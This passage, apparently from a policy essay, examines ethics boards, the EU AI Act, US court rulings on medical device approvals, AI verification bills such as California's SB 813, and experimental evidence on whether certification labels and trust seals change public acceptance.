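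None of the 17 thought a conventional research ethics board was enough. They noted that such boards review only research and were not designed to monitor a system after deployment. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes a half-day workshop in March 2024 where committee members and researchers at the University of Oxford were more optimistic. They generally agreed that existing principles and committees provided a good basis for reviewing AI research. Participants wanted quicker decisions, specialist advisers and periodic reviews to keep up with changing methods. Some feared that committees would be too strict with a project just because it used AI.

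Kerasidou and colleagues also cite a warning from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, that committees lacking guidance on AI risk reducing AI ethics to data governance. Many turn to data protection law, which has clear requirements for collecting, storing and using data. Checklist compliance could develop in AI review this way without anyone intending it, because a committee with no agreed way to judge a system's effects on society will naturally spend its time on the rules it does have.

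*The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups*, a September 2026 interview study, covers 11 companies that look for signs of illness in people's voices. Two had not sought any ethics review of their own. The founder of one did not know how review boards worked, and the other company reasoned that its team members at academic institutions did not need such a review. Of the nine that obtained a review, three used commercial or central boards. Another described itself as "purely private", with no connection to any public institution, although a national research ethics committee had approved its clinical study.

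### Which boards let researchers in

Researchers usually need a board's permission to observe it, and boards often refuse. Six turned Stark down before she found three that agreed. She wrote in 2007 that the boards she studied in depth were among the better-functioning ones she had seen, partly because she avoided some whose judgments made her uneasy. The boards that let her record their meetings also wanted to support research that could improve review boards, which suggested to her that they were already open to criticism.

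Commercial boards have been harder to study. Klitzman, Appelbaum and colleagues (2020) approached boards that review a study on behalf of all its sites, but the four largest commercial ones declined to take part, as reported in *When IRBs Say No to Participating in Research about Single IRBs*. GAO avoided this problem by testing commercial boards undercover.

Studying only boards that accept observers probably makes boards in general look better than they are. If members at leading medical centres overlook a study's benefits while being recorded, members of boards that refuse observers may well do the same. But the careful discussions that Lidz and Stark heard may be less common elsewhere.

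## Legal texts: what reviewers may consider and what approval confers

The boards that Lidz and his colleagues recorded often skipped questions that the Common Rule requires them to consider. The rule also bars boards from considering one question, and its definitions exclude some projects from review altogether. AI laws contain similar limits. Legal texts also determine an approval's legal effect, since a court may have to accept it as a complete defence or may weigh it with the other evidence. The critics' charge is strongest when an approval has a narrow scope but gives strong legal protection.

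### The limit on long-range effects

Under section 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule, boards must weigh a study's risks against its benefits and the importance of the knowledge. In assessing those risks, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy.

Suppose researchers want to train software to detect lies from facial movements, using volunteers who answer questions on camera. The board can ask whether the questions will upset the volunteers and who will see the recordings. Border guards might later use the software on asylum seekers, but the board should not count that as a risk, because the harm would come from applying the results. It may, however, count the importance of the knowledge in the study's favour, and that importance may depend on the same future uses. The rule therefore lets a board consider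 some benefits of applying the results, but not the harms.

There are good reasons for the limit. A board can rarely predict what others will do with a finding, and nobody elected its members to judge public policy. In the experiment by Ceci and his colleagues, boards refused studies of discrimination mainly because the findings might have political effects. Without the limit, a board could defend such refusals as ordinary risk assessment.

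### Projects that never reach a board

The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts or supports, and institutions can choose to apply it more widely. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, which leaves out routine police use of face recognition. The 2018 version also expressly excludes information that criminal justice agencies collect solely for investigations, as well as authorized intelligence, homeland security and defence operations. These exclusions cover some of the most disputed uses of AI.

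A Facebook experiment shows how the definitions can fail to cover a project. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock described it in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). For a week in January 2012, Facebook left some posts out of the news feeds of 689,003 users. Some users saw fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, while control groups lost posts at random. People who saw fewer positive posts then used fewer positive words themselves, by about one word in a thousand. Facebook did not ask the users for permission beforehand. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock treated the users' acceptance of the company's data policy as informed consent.

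Hancock worked at Cornell University, whose board decided it did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment and Hancock had seen only the results. As a private company, Facebook had no duty to follow the Common Rule. The journal that published the study confirmed this in an editorial expression of concern, but added that users might not have properly consented or had a chance to opt out.

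The psychologist Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal, told Adrienne LaFrance of The Atlantic (2014, *Even the Editor of Facebook's Mood Study Thought It Was Creepy*) that the study had concerned her until the authors said their board had approved it. In fact, Cornell's board had decided only that the project was outside its remit. As with the registration number in GAO's undercover test, an experienced professional gave an official decision more weight than it deserved.

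The bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued in Wired's *Everything You Need to Know About Facebook's Controversial Emotion Experiment* (2014) that a review board could have approved the experiment and waived some of the consent requirements because the risk was low. The board would have judged only that one-week experiment. Its review would not have covered whether a company should be able to influence the mood of hundreds of millions of people through its ordinary ranking of posts.

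### What the EU AI Act bans and what it allows

The EU AI Act of 2024 sorts systems largely by what people use them for, so EU legislators had to take a position on many contested uses themselves. Article 5 bans some of these uses, including social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images, and predicting solely from a person's profile that they will commit a crime. These bans have applied since February 2025. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), legislators have since added a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which began to apply on 2 December 2026.

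Article 5 also prohibits police from using live face recognition in public places, except to search for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must pass a law before its police can use any of these exceptions. Each use also needs authorization from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours.

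An employer may not use AI to infer its workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons, but border authorities may use AI as "polygraphs or similar tools" if other EU or national law permits it. The Act classes these tools as high-risk, which brings duties but no ban. According to its introductory text, which mentions polygraphs in particular, this classification does not make a use lawful. The Act therefore regulates how such a system must work, while other laws determine whether anyone may use it.

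Most high-risk systems need no outside reviewer. In areas such as employment, education, policing and border control, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks its quality management, compares its technical documents with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process matches the documents. It then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules. Remote face recognition and some other biometric systems need assessment by a certification body, unless the provider has fully applied recognised technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices follows the existing rules for those products, which often require an outside check.

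Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to consider risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, but only those that design, development or technical information could reasonably reduce or remove. An objection to interrogating asylum seekers by machine at all falls outside the provider's risk management, because no redesign would resolve it. The Common Rule has a similar limit, but the one in Article 9 applies to a company judging its own product.

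The provider must reduce the risks that do count until it judges the remaining risk "acceptable". The Act sets no general threshold for this. Technical standards can help, and a system that follows the recognised ones is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. But deciding how many false accusations are acceptable at a border is partly a moral decision, even if a standards committee makes it.

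Passing its own assessment does not permanently protect a provider. If an authority finds that a compliant system still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 82 says the authority must require corrective action, which can include withdrawing the system.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 gives a second task to the organisation that uses the system. Before first using most kinds of high-risk AI, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess its impact on fundamental rights. So must organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The assessment covers:

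- how, for how long and how often the organisation will use the system
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and which harms they could suffer
- how humans will oversee it
- what the organisation will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain.

The user then sends the results to a national authority on a standard form, but does not have to wait for approval. Article 27 also does not explicitly require the user to show that the use is necessary, or to abandon it if the harms are too great. Under EU data protection law, however, an impact assessment must consider whether processing people's data is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. A border agency could therefore have to assess this even though Article 27 does not include this requirement.

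Listing the affected groups can still be valuable. An agency that has written down that its system could lead to false accusations against traumatised refugees will find it harder to claim later that nobody foresaw them. Public authorities must also put a summary of the findings in an EU database, but police, migration and border authorities enter theirs in a section the public cannot see.

None of these duties applies yet. The duties for systems in areas such as policing, employment and borders were due to begin in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The National Law Review reports that the July 2026 amendment postponed the first group to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

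The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and systems developed solely for scientific research. Developers can test a product in the laboratory before sale without meeting the Act's requirements. The Act does require an authority's approval for trials of high-risk systems in real conditions, but a trial counts as approved if the authority has not responded within 30 days, unless national law provides otherwise.

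### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the EU promised trustworthy AI but then confused trustworthiness with acceptable risk. After reviewing research on trust in public-sector AI, they conclude that the EU has a simplistic view of trust and oversells what its law can do. They warn that people's trust in a system may not match how trustworthy it is.

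A claimant can reasonably distrust an agency that uses a benefits algorithm, even if an expert reasonably finds the algorithm's error rate acceptable. The agency may have treated claimants badly before, or it may ignore appeals. A CE mark addresses neither concern, but an official could easily present it as a reason to trust the system.

Laux and his colleagues were writing about the proposed law. The final Act partly answers their objection by adding the fundamental rights impact assessment and a right to an explanation of certain decisions. But for most high-risk systems, the provider still judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it benefits from deciding that it is.

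### Whether legislatures should decide which uses are allowed

Defenders of narrow review can reply that legislatures should decide which uses to allow, and reviewers should check only whether a permitted system works properly. Voters can remove legislators but not laboratory scientists or the members of an ethics board. *The Belmont Report* suggested a similar division in 1979, when it made "members of the larger society" responsible for recognising the longer-term risks of new knowledge. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawmakers should set the criteria for which AI systems need verification, and that verifiers should not decide by themselves which risks warrant regulation.

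The argument is persuasive where a legislature has decided whether to allow a use. If a European country passes a law allowing police to use live face recognition to search for missing children, a laboratory that tests only the software's accuracy is not hiding a political question, because opponents know which law they want to change and who voted for it.

In the Welsh case, by contrast, Parliament had passed no specific law on live face recognition when the National Physical Laboratory tested the police software in 2022. The laboratory was right not to decide whether police should scan crowds, but no legislature had decided either. So in practice the police decided, and they cited the test when they brought the cameras back.

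A legislature's silence about a use could be read as a choice to permit it. This is more plausible for a private company, which may generally do what the law does not forbid, than for a police force, which needs legal authority to interfere with people's privacy. The Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in 2020 partly because the existing rules left officers too much discretion over where to use facial recognition cameras and whom to look for.

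A legislature can also set technical duties for an AI use without deciding whether to permit it. EU legislators did this when they classed border lie detectors as high-risk and left permission to other laws. An agency could complete every assessment in the AI Act without anyone in a parliament having considered whether it should use machines to judge asylum seekers' honesty.

Reviewers could respect this division of labour and still prevent confusion by naming in the approval the law that permits the use, or stating that they found no such law. This would take a sentence or two and would not require them to take a political position.

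### Brief and thorough reviews of medical devices

The legal effect of an approval matters most when someone has been hurt. US courts have had to decide what that effect is for medical devices, because a 1976 law prevents states from imposing safety requirements that differ from federal ones. A successful injury claim can amount to such a requirement, since it may force a manufacturer to change its design. The Supreme Court considered two kinds of FDA review, each in a patient's lawsuit against the manufacturer Medtronic.

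Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker's wire through a short review for devices substantially equivalent to ones on the market before the 1976 medical device law. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court noted that this review took an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for full premarket approval, and that it examined equivalence, not safety. The FDA had told Medtronic that clearance was not an endorsement of the wire's safety. The Court allowed Lohr's claims to proceed.

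A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment and injured him. The catheter had gone through full premarket approval, in which the FDA weighs a device's likely benefits against its risks. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that this approval had imposed federal requirements on the device, and that those requirements barred Riegel's state-law claims over matters such as design and labelling. Patients can still sue if a manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements and state law provides a remedy.

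Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, argued that a jury sees the patient a device has injured but not the patients it has helped, whereas the FDA considers both. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant to take compensation away from injured patients. Both concerns would apply to AI. A regulator can take a wider view than a jury, but people harmed by its mistakes may be unable to get compensation.

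The two cases suggest the sensible principle that an approval should settle only questions the reviewer has examined thoroughly. Few devices receive such a review. The Court reported in *Riegel* that in 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices through the short procedure and gave full approval to 32.

A thorough review does not automatically block claims, however. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a woman keep the damages she had won after losing an arm to an injected drug, although the FDA had approved the drug and its label. The 1976 medical device law has a clause overriding state requirements, but Congress had passed no such clause for prescription drugs. Legislators therefore decide how far an approval protects a manufacturer from claims, and that protection need not match the depth of the review.

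### How California's SB 813 lost its liability shield

The first version of California's SB 813, from March 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), if a system was certified when an injury occurred, the certification would have been a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The defence would have covered the developer and any company or person using the system.

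This went further than *Riegel*, which still allows patients to sue manufacturers that break federal requirements. It also depended on a review whose depth the bill left largely to the certifiers. They would have audited their own independence and written their own plans, which the attorney general could accept or reject but not modify.

The committee's analysis gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer for negligence. The analysis adds that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers in a certified system, so that nobody could later show they had caused harm intentionally. Certifiers competing for clients might also lower their standards, much as review boards can when researchers shop for a lenient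 one. Three advocacy groups noted that a developer would keep its protection even while the certifier was withdrawing the certificate.

Supporters replied that the state could not write detailed rules fast enough to keep up with AI. They said independent experts could update their standards more quickly, and the legal protection would give companies a reason to volunteer. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, published by Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill, describes the reward as a trusted signal and "legal clarity". Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that certified systems would still carry some risk, but less than the industry standard. The committee noted that Fathom hoped to become a certifier, which gave it an interest in the scheme. Fathom says it takes no corporate donations.

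Some supporters also want certification to increase acceptance. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a handout for Minnesota legislators, promises verified companies a "gold standard" seal and argues that their products would become more trusted and widely used, which would make legitimation part of the reward. It suggests that states could add "legal certainty or tort protection", meaning protection from injury claims.

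In spring 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken the protection. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the new version as a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care. A court would have presumed this at the start, but an injured person could have overcome the presumption with evidence. People who sue for negligence usually have to prove a lack of care anyway, so the presumption would have helped developers much less than the original defence. The bill did not pass that year.

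The bill returned in 2026 without the shield. The version in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) would have created a state commission to set minimum standards and stricter voluntary ones. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that it was unclear whether these standards would be advice or regulation in practice. Legislators later dropped the commission too.

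Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to develop criteria for designating independent verification organizations. Developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

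That wording refers to whether an audit was performed, not whether the system passed it. A developer could present a good audit as evidence of care, and an injured person could use a bad one as evidence that the developer knew about a fault. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the first version, said courts could already do something close to this. But Edelman's research on employment law suggests that judges may eventually give an audit more weight than the statute requires, particularly if most large developers have one.

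The final law also states that it does not amount to a state endorsement of any AI system, and the agency must publish a similar notice on its website. An official number lent credibility to GAO's fake company, which suggests that a notice may not be enough.

According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, which requires anyone carrying out certain AI audits to register with the state from 2029. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because it feared conflicting rules across the country.

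### Protection in other state and federal proposals

Among other states, Connecticut enacted a pilot programme in May 2026 that allows up to five organisations to verify AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues report that verified companies can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. Illinois is more demanding and requires large frontier developers to undergo annual audits from 2028. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether verification organisations would be useful.

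The New York State Assembly bill *A. 11636* (2026) would also make verification compulsory without offering legal protection in return. Each year, a verifier would check whether a large frontier developer had followed its own safety framework and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk matched the findings. Until 2029, the developer could choose any verifier, provided that neither had a financial stake in the other. After that, it would have to choose from a state-accredited list. The verifier would also identify where the framework needed more clarity, but the bill does not require it to judge whether the framework is strict enough.

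Two related proposals in Congress would protect the verifier: the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, and the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists as H.R. 9925. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its willful misconduct had caused death or serious physical injury. The injured person would need clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that had followed its legal duties and the government's guidance could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

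The bill gives developers no such immunity, but it would stop states from imposing new duties on them concerning disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. This could displace Illinois's audit requirement. States could still enforce laws that do not single out AI developers, so ordinary negligence claims would probably survive.

One argument for protecting verifiers from liability is that a small organisation could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and few would accept the work if they might have to. Victims could still sue the developer, which would remain liable. But the protection would remove one of the verifier's reasons to be careful, leaving mainly the risk of losing its licence and reputation.

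The table shows what each measure offers. Its entries for Connecticut, Illinois, Ohio and the Great American AI Act are based on Kalkar and colleagues' October 2026 summary.

| Measure | Status | Verification | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, March 2025 version | Replaced | Voluntary | Full defence for certified AI, except for intentional misconduct |
| California SB 813, May 2025 version | Replaced | Voluntary | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
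| California SB 813, final version | Signed September 2026 | Voluntary | None; an audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Voluntary pilot | "Evidentiary support" in civil cases |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Compulsory from 2028 for large frontier developers | None listed |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Voluntary licence for verifiers | None listed |
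| New York A. 11636 | Introduced July 2026 | Compulsory for large frontier developers | None |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Compulsory for large frontier developers | Immunity for verifiers, except for willful misconduct |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | Compulsory for the largest frontier developers | Immunity for verifiers, with a narrow exception for willful misconduct |

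The compulsory schemes weaken one argument for a safe harbour. Supporters of the original SB 813 expected legal protection to persuade companies to accept verification, but Illinois has required audits without offering that protection. Protection could still make sense where a state wants voluntary checks on many smaller companies, if the standard is well above what they would do anyway.

The FRONTIER Act also challenges the division between legislators and reviewers. It would count a developer's precautions as adequate only if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a private verifier would have to judge how much good the model will do. That judgment is much broader than an accuracy test, and defenders of narrow review would normally leave it to elected officials.

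The bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The definition covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage through, for example, weapons assistance or loss of control. It excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A verifier could therefore find a model acceptable without considering whether the government should use it to monitor protesters. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a poorly built system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most.

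### Confining a finding to one use

Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply to a defined service or decision process, and never to a developer or a family of models in general, so that an approval does not extend beyond what the reviewer examined. The verifier would record the version it tested, the purpose, the permitted and excluded uses, the people affected, and anything it had left out. A finding would not transfer automatically to another setting or group of people, and a new version of the model would need a fresh review.

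The same model might draft e-mails for one company and screen job applicants for another. Under this proposal, the second company could not rely on a finding about the first company's use. A verifier could conclude that it had too little evidence to decide, so a developer could not pass by withholding information. Each review would end with a public statement of its scope and limits.

If states adopted this approach, they could limit legal protection in the same way. A company would get credit in court only for the use the verifier had examined, much as the Court in *Lohr* refused to treat an equivalence check as a judgment on safety. This would cost more because companies would need separate reviews for different uses and new reviews as models changed. Several of the paper's authors belong to organisations that work on AI evaluation and could benefit from the extra demand, but the argument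 does not depend on their interests.

The proposal deals better with borrowed approval than with approval of a contested use. Suppose a verifier finds that a lie detector meets every requirement for questioning asylum seekers at a particular border. The developer could not use that finding to sell the system to employers, but the disputed use would still have received a favourable result. Unless the requirements covered whether the use was justified, the public statement would have to disclose that nobody had assessed this. SB 813 does not require its verifiers to make such a statement.

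## Experiments and surveys on whether approval changes acceptance

Supporters of AI certification hope that a seal will make people trust products more, and critics fear that this trust will be undeserved. Experiments give each side some support. People think a decision is fairer if they had a chance to speak, even when they spoke too late to change it. Some experiments also find that a certificate raises trust in an AI system. But researchers have mostly measured whether people trust a system or are willing to use it, rather than whether they accept its use by a police force or an employer.

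### A hearing after the decision

In 1990 the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published an experiment on whether people value being heard only because it might change the outcome. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) describes the design. Students did a simulated job in which the experimenter set their workload, and the researchers randomly divided them into three groups. The first group had no say. For the second, the experimenter proposed a demanding schedule, asked for the students' views and moved it towards what they wanted. For the third, he announced that his decision was final, invited comments anyway, listened, and calmly repeated the decision.

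The second group gave the highest fairness ratings, perhaps partly because of the concession they won. The third group won no concession but still rated the procedure significantly fairer than the students with no say did. They also felt they had more control, although the experimenter had told them they had none.

Lind and his colleagues expected the effect to be more common where an authority hides that comments make no difference. A city that consults residents about police cameras after signing the contract would be in that position. However, the students had little at stake, and they rated the fairness of a procedure rather than having to accept something they thought was wrong.

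MacCoun calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword" because it helps people with conflicting interests cooperate but also lets authorities win consent while conceding little. In one case he recounts, lawyers had worked out a settlement, but the plaintiff wanted her day in court. She agreed to settle after the judge put on his robe, sat her in the witness chair of an empty courtroom and let her tell her story. An insurance executive once asked MacCoun how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest their claims.

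The plaintiff may have accepted a good settlement, and being heard may have mattered to her for its own sake. MacCoun's anecdotes show that people in authority understand the effect, but not how often they abuse it. He complains that researchers have neglected this question and suggests studying when and why authorities choose empty procedures.

Fair treatment also predicts what people do. In a study of court-ordered arbitration in nine US states, litigants could reject the arbitrator's award and go to trial. Their view of the procedure's fairness predicted acceptance more strongly than the size of the award (standardized coefficients of 0.47 and 0.20). Such studies cannot prove that fairness caused acceptance, but together with the laboratory experiments they make it likely.

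### Moral objections and second-hand reports

People seem less persuaded by fair procedure when they hold a strong moral view of the outcome. MacCoun reviews experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues in which people judged a criminal conviction. A fair trial made the verdict seem fairer when the case was ambiguous, but people who had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent thought the conviction unfair however well the court had conducted the trial. In another of Skitka's studies, deeply held moral beliefs predicted better than views of the procedure whether people accepted Supreme Court or legislative decisions.

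This is some of the most relevant evidence on contested uses, and it counts against the simplest version of the critics' charge. Someone who believes that scanning crowds is wrong will probably not change their mind because a laboratory has tested the software. Approval would then mainly sway people who are undecided or have not thought about the issue, who may well be the majority. MacCoun also doubts that moral conviction always makes people indifferent to procedure, since litigants feel strongly about their own cases and still respond to fair treatment.

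In 1993 the political scientist Jeffery Mondak varied whether people heard that the US Supreme Court had followed scrupulous procedures, and found no effect on the Court's legitimacy. MacCoun finds this experiment less persuasive than others because Mondak could not vary what the Court actually did. The design is still realistic as a test of approval, because most people learn of an approval second-hand. Someone who reads a police press release, for example, learns only that somebody followed the proper steps.

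But an approval might influence people more when the system is unfamiliar. Lind and the psychologist Kees van den Bos found that giving people a chance to speak had less effect when they already knew whether an authority was trustworthy. Few people have long-standing opinions about a new AI product, as Americans do about the Supreme Court.

### Certificates for AI systems

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants said whether they trusted a fictional system and would use it. Some of them first saw a "trustworthy AI" certification label. The label raised intention to use the system by about 0.5 to 2.5 points on a seven-point scale. The smallest effect came from the largest and most representative sample, 846 people recruited in the UK. The two earlier experiments used convenience samples recruited through social media and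 direct messages.

In the UK experiment, participants who did not see a label read that the system "has not received a certification label". An uncertified company would rarely announce this, and reading it may have put people off. Some of the half-point difference could therefore be due to this statement rather than to the label.

The label also covered more than a technical test. Participants read that a panel of experts had checked the system against criteria from a European Commission expert group, and the label in the UK experiment listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Trusting the system more would be reasonable if a real panel had done that work. The experiment does not show that people would respond the same way to a narrow accuracy test, or that they would overlook its limits.

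In a preregistered study, *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that AI trust seals generally did not affect trust, although trust rose among participants who trusted the issuing institution. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood those seals least.

In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) had people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The two groups did not judge specific scenarios significantly differently, but the "trustworthy" group found the technology easier to use and more benevolent. Because both groups read guidelines, the experiment tests the choice of word, not the effect of having an approval.

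*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites further null results and evidence that seals on shopping websites increased trust. It also describes a proposed "tipping point", above which a label adds nothing because people already trust the system. If so, a label would have the most effect on systems that people distrust, which could include many contested ones.

The table compares the main experiments, including one on a bacteria-detection system that OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarizes.

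| Experiment | Participants | What people were told | Contested use? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Almeida and colleagues, first | 128, mostly in Germany | The system has a "trustworthy AI" label | Arguably: screening job applicants | Intention to use rose by 1.1 points out of 7 |
| de Almeida and colleagues, second | 232, mostly in Germany | As above, with or without a list of requirements | Arguably: screening job applicants | Rose by 2.5 points with the list and 2.2 without it |
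| de Almeida and colleagues, third | 846, UK | The system has, or has not, received a label | Screening job applicants, or recommending music | Rose by about 0.55 points, with no clear difference between the uses |
| Wischnewski and colleagues | Online participants | The system has a trust seal | Not varied | No general effect on trust |
| Dorsch and Deroy | 478, online | Guidelines for "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI | Not varied: AI in cars | No significant effect on judgments of scenarios |
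| OwnYourAI's summary | 644, online | The system is certified | No: detecting bacteria | Trust before use was 3.53 with a certificate and 3.19 without |

### Trust in a system and acceptance of its use

De Almeida and colleagues measured acceptance by asking people whether they intended to use systems like the fictional one. This is a sensible measure for music recommendations, because the listener decides whether to use them. It works less well when someone else makes that decision. A job applicant may go along with an employer's automated screening while thinking the employer has no right to do it, and people scanned by a police camera are not its users, so a question about intended use doesn't measure whether they accept it.

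Their third experiment came closest to varying how disputed the use was. Half the participants judged a system for screening job applicants, and the other half judged a system for recommending music. The researchers expected the label to matter more for hiring, where the stakes were higher, but found no significant difference. The label's estimated effect on intention was 0.17 points larger for hiring, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.56. At the upper end of that interval, the effect would be about twice as large for hiring as for music, so the experiment does not rule out a large difference.

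A use can also have high stakes without being disputed. Few people object to surgeons performing heart operations, for example. Hiring and music differ in how much harm an error would do, how familiar the technology is and whether people object to its purpose, so even a clear result would have been hard to attribute to any one of these differences.

*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) reports an earlier survey of 302 people in Switzerland, which found that labels could ease concerns about data, such as privacy, but might not address other concerns. This suggests that people can tell what a label covers from what it leaves out, at least when researchers ask them to think about it.

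Governments find it harder to win support than companies do, because they need it from citizens who will never use the system. In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest ran two survey experiments on whether government messages can convince citizens that a particular AI project is trustworthy. They stress the limits of such messages and also examined the role of citizens' existing attitudes.

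Polls that Brundage and colleagues cite suggest that Americans prefer evaluation by independent experts to a company's own assessment, and even to direct government testing. The polls do not show whether a good result would change anyone's mind about a use of AI.

### Online trust seals

Website trust seals predate AI certificates. From the late 1990s, companies paid certifiers for a seal meant to reassure visitors about privacy. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman (2009) tested whether certified sites deserved that trust. He studied about half a million popular sites using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he served on. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new e-mail address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed each site's downloads to check for spyware.

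Benjamin Edelman found that 50 of the 924 sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were untrustworthy (5.4%), compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. The certified sites still did worse when he accounted for popularity and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. BBBOnLine, a rival privacy seal, involved a more detailed evaluation. Only three of its 287 certified sites were untrustworthy, though the difference from uncertified sites could be chance. BBBOnLine was slow and had few members, and it later closed to new applicants.

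TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an early version of Benjamin Edelman's study. It said that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, and that one of the four sites Edelman cited as examples had never been certified. It also said that 12% of applicants failed on average, and that every successful applicant had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both rates are higher than those most research ethics boards report. Neither rules out the problem Edelman found, because neither shows which sites choose to apply.

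The dispute was partly about what the TRUSTe seal covered. TRUSTe checked privacy practices, and its rules did not restrict adware or how much e-mail a site could send. Benjamin Edelman argued that ordinary users took the seal as a general sign of good business practice. If he was right, the seal reassured people about things TRUSTe had not examined, which is what critics fear from AI approvals. He had less evidence about users than about sites. One certified company reported more registrations after adding the seal, and a separate study of shopping websites found that merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers.

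### How certification can attract the wrong companies

Economists call this problem adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the people whose hidden qualities make them the worst customers for it. Suppose 900 sound companies and 100 unsound ones sell AI systems. Only 10% of the sound companies apply for a certificate, because they already have good reputations. The unsound companies need the reassurance more, so 40% of them apply. The certifier approves all 90 sound applicants and, because its checks are weak, 30 of the 40 unsound ones.

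Of the 120 certified systems, 30 (25%) are unsound, compared with 70 (8%) of the 880 uncertified ones. A buyer should therefore trust a certified system less than an uncertified one, even though the certifier favoured sound systems.

Benjamin Edelman uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to derive the condition for a certificate to be good news:

P(certified | sound) > P(certified | unsound)

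Certification indicates soundness only if sound companies are more likely to be certified than unsound ones. In the example, 10% of sound companies and 30% of unsound ones are certified. To reverse the result, the certifier would have to reject more than three-quarters of the unsound applicants. If it approved only four of the 40, then 4% of certified systems would be unsound, compared with 11% of uncertified ones.

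Selection can also favor sound companies if they find the checks easy to pass and unsound ones stay away. Fees make it harder for a certifier to be strict, because it loses income when it turns companies away. A compulsory scheme such as the Illinois audits avoids selection among the developers it covers, since all of them must take part. A voluntary scheme that offers legal protection could make selection worse by attracting companies that expect to be sued.

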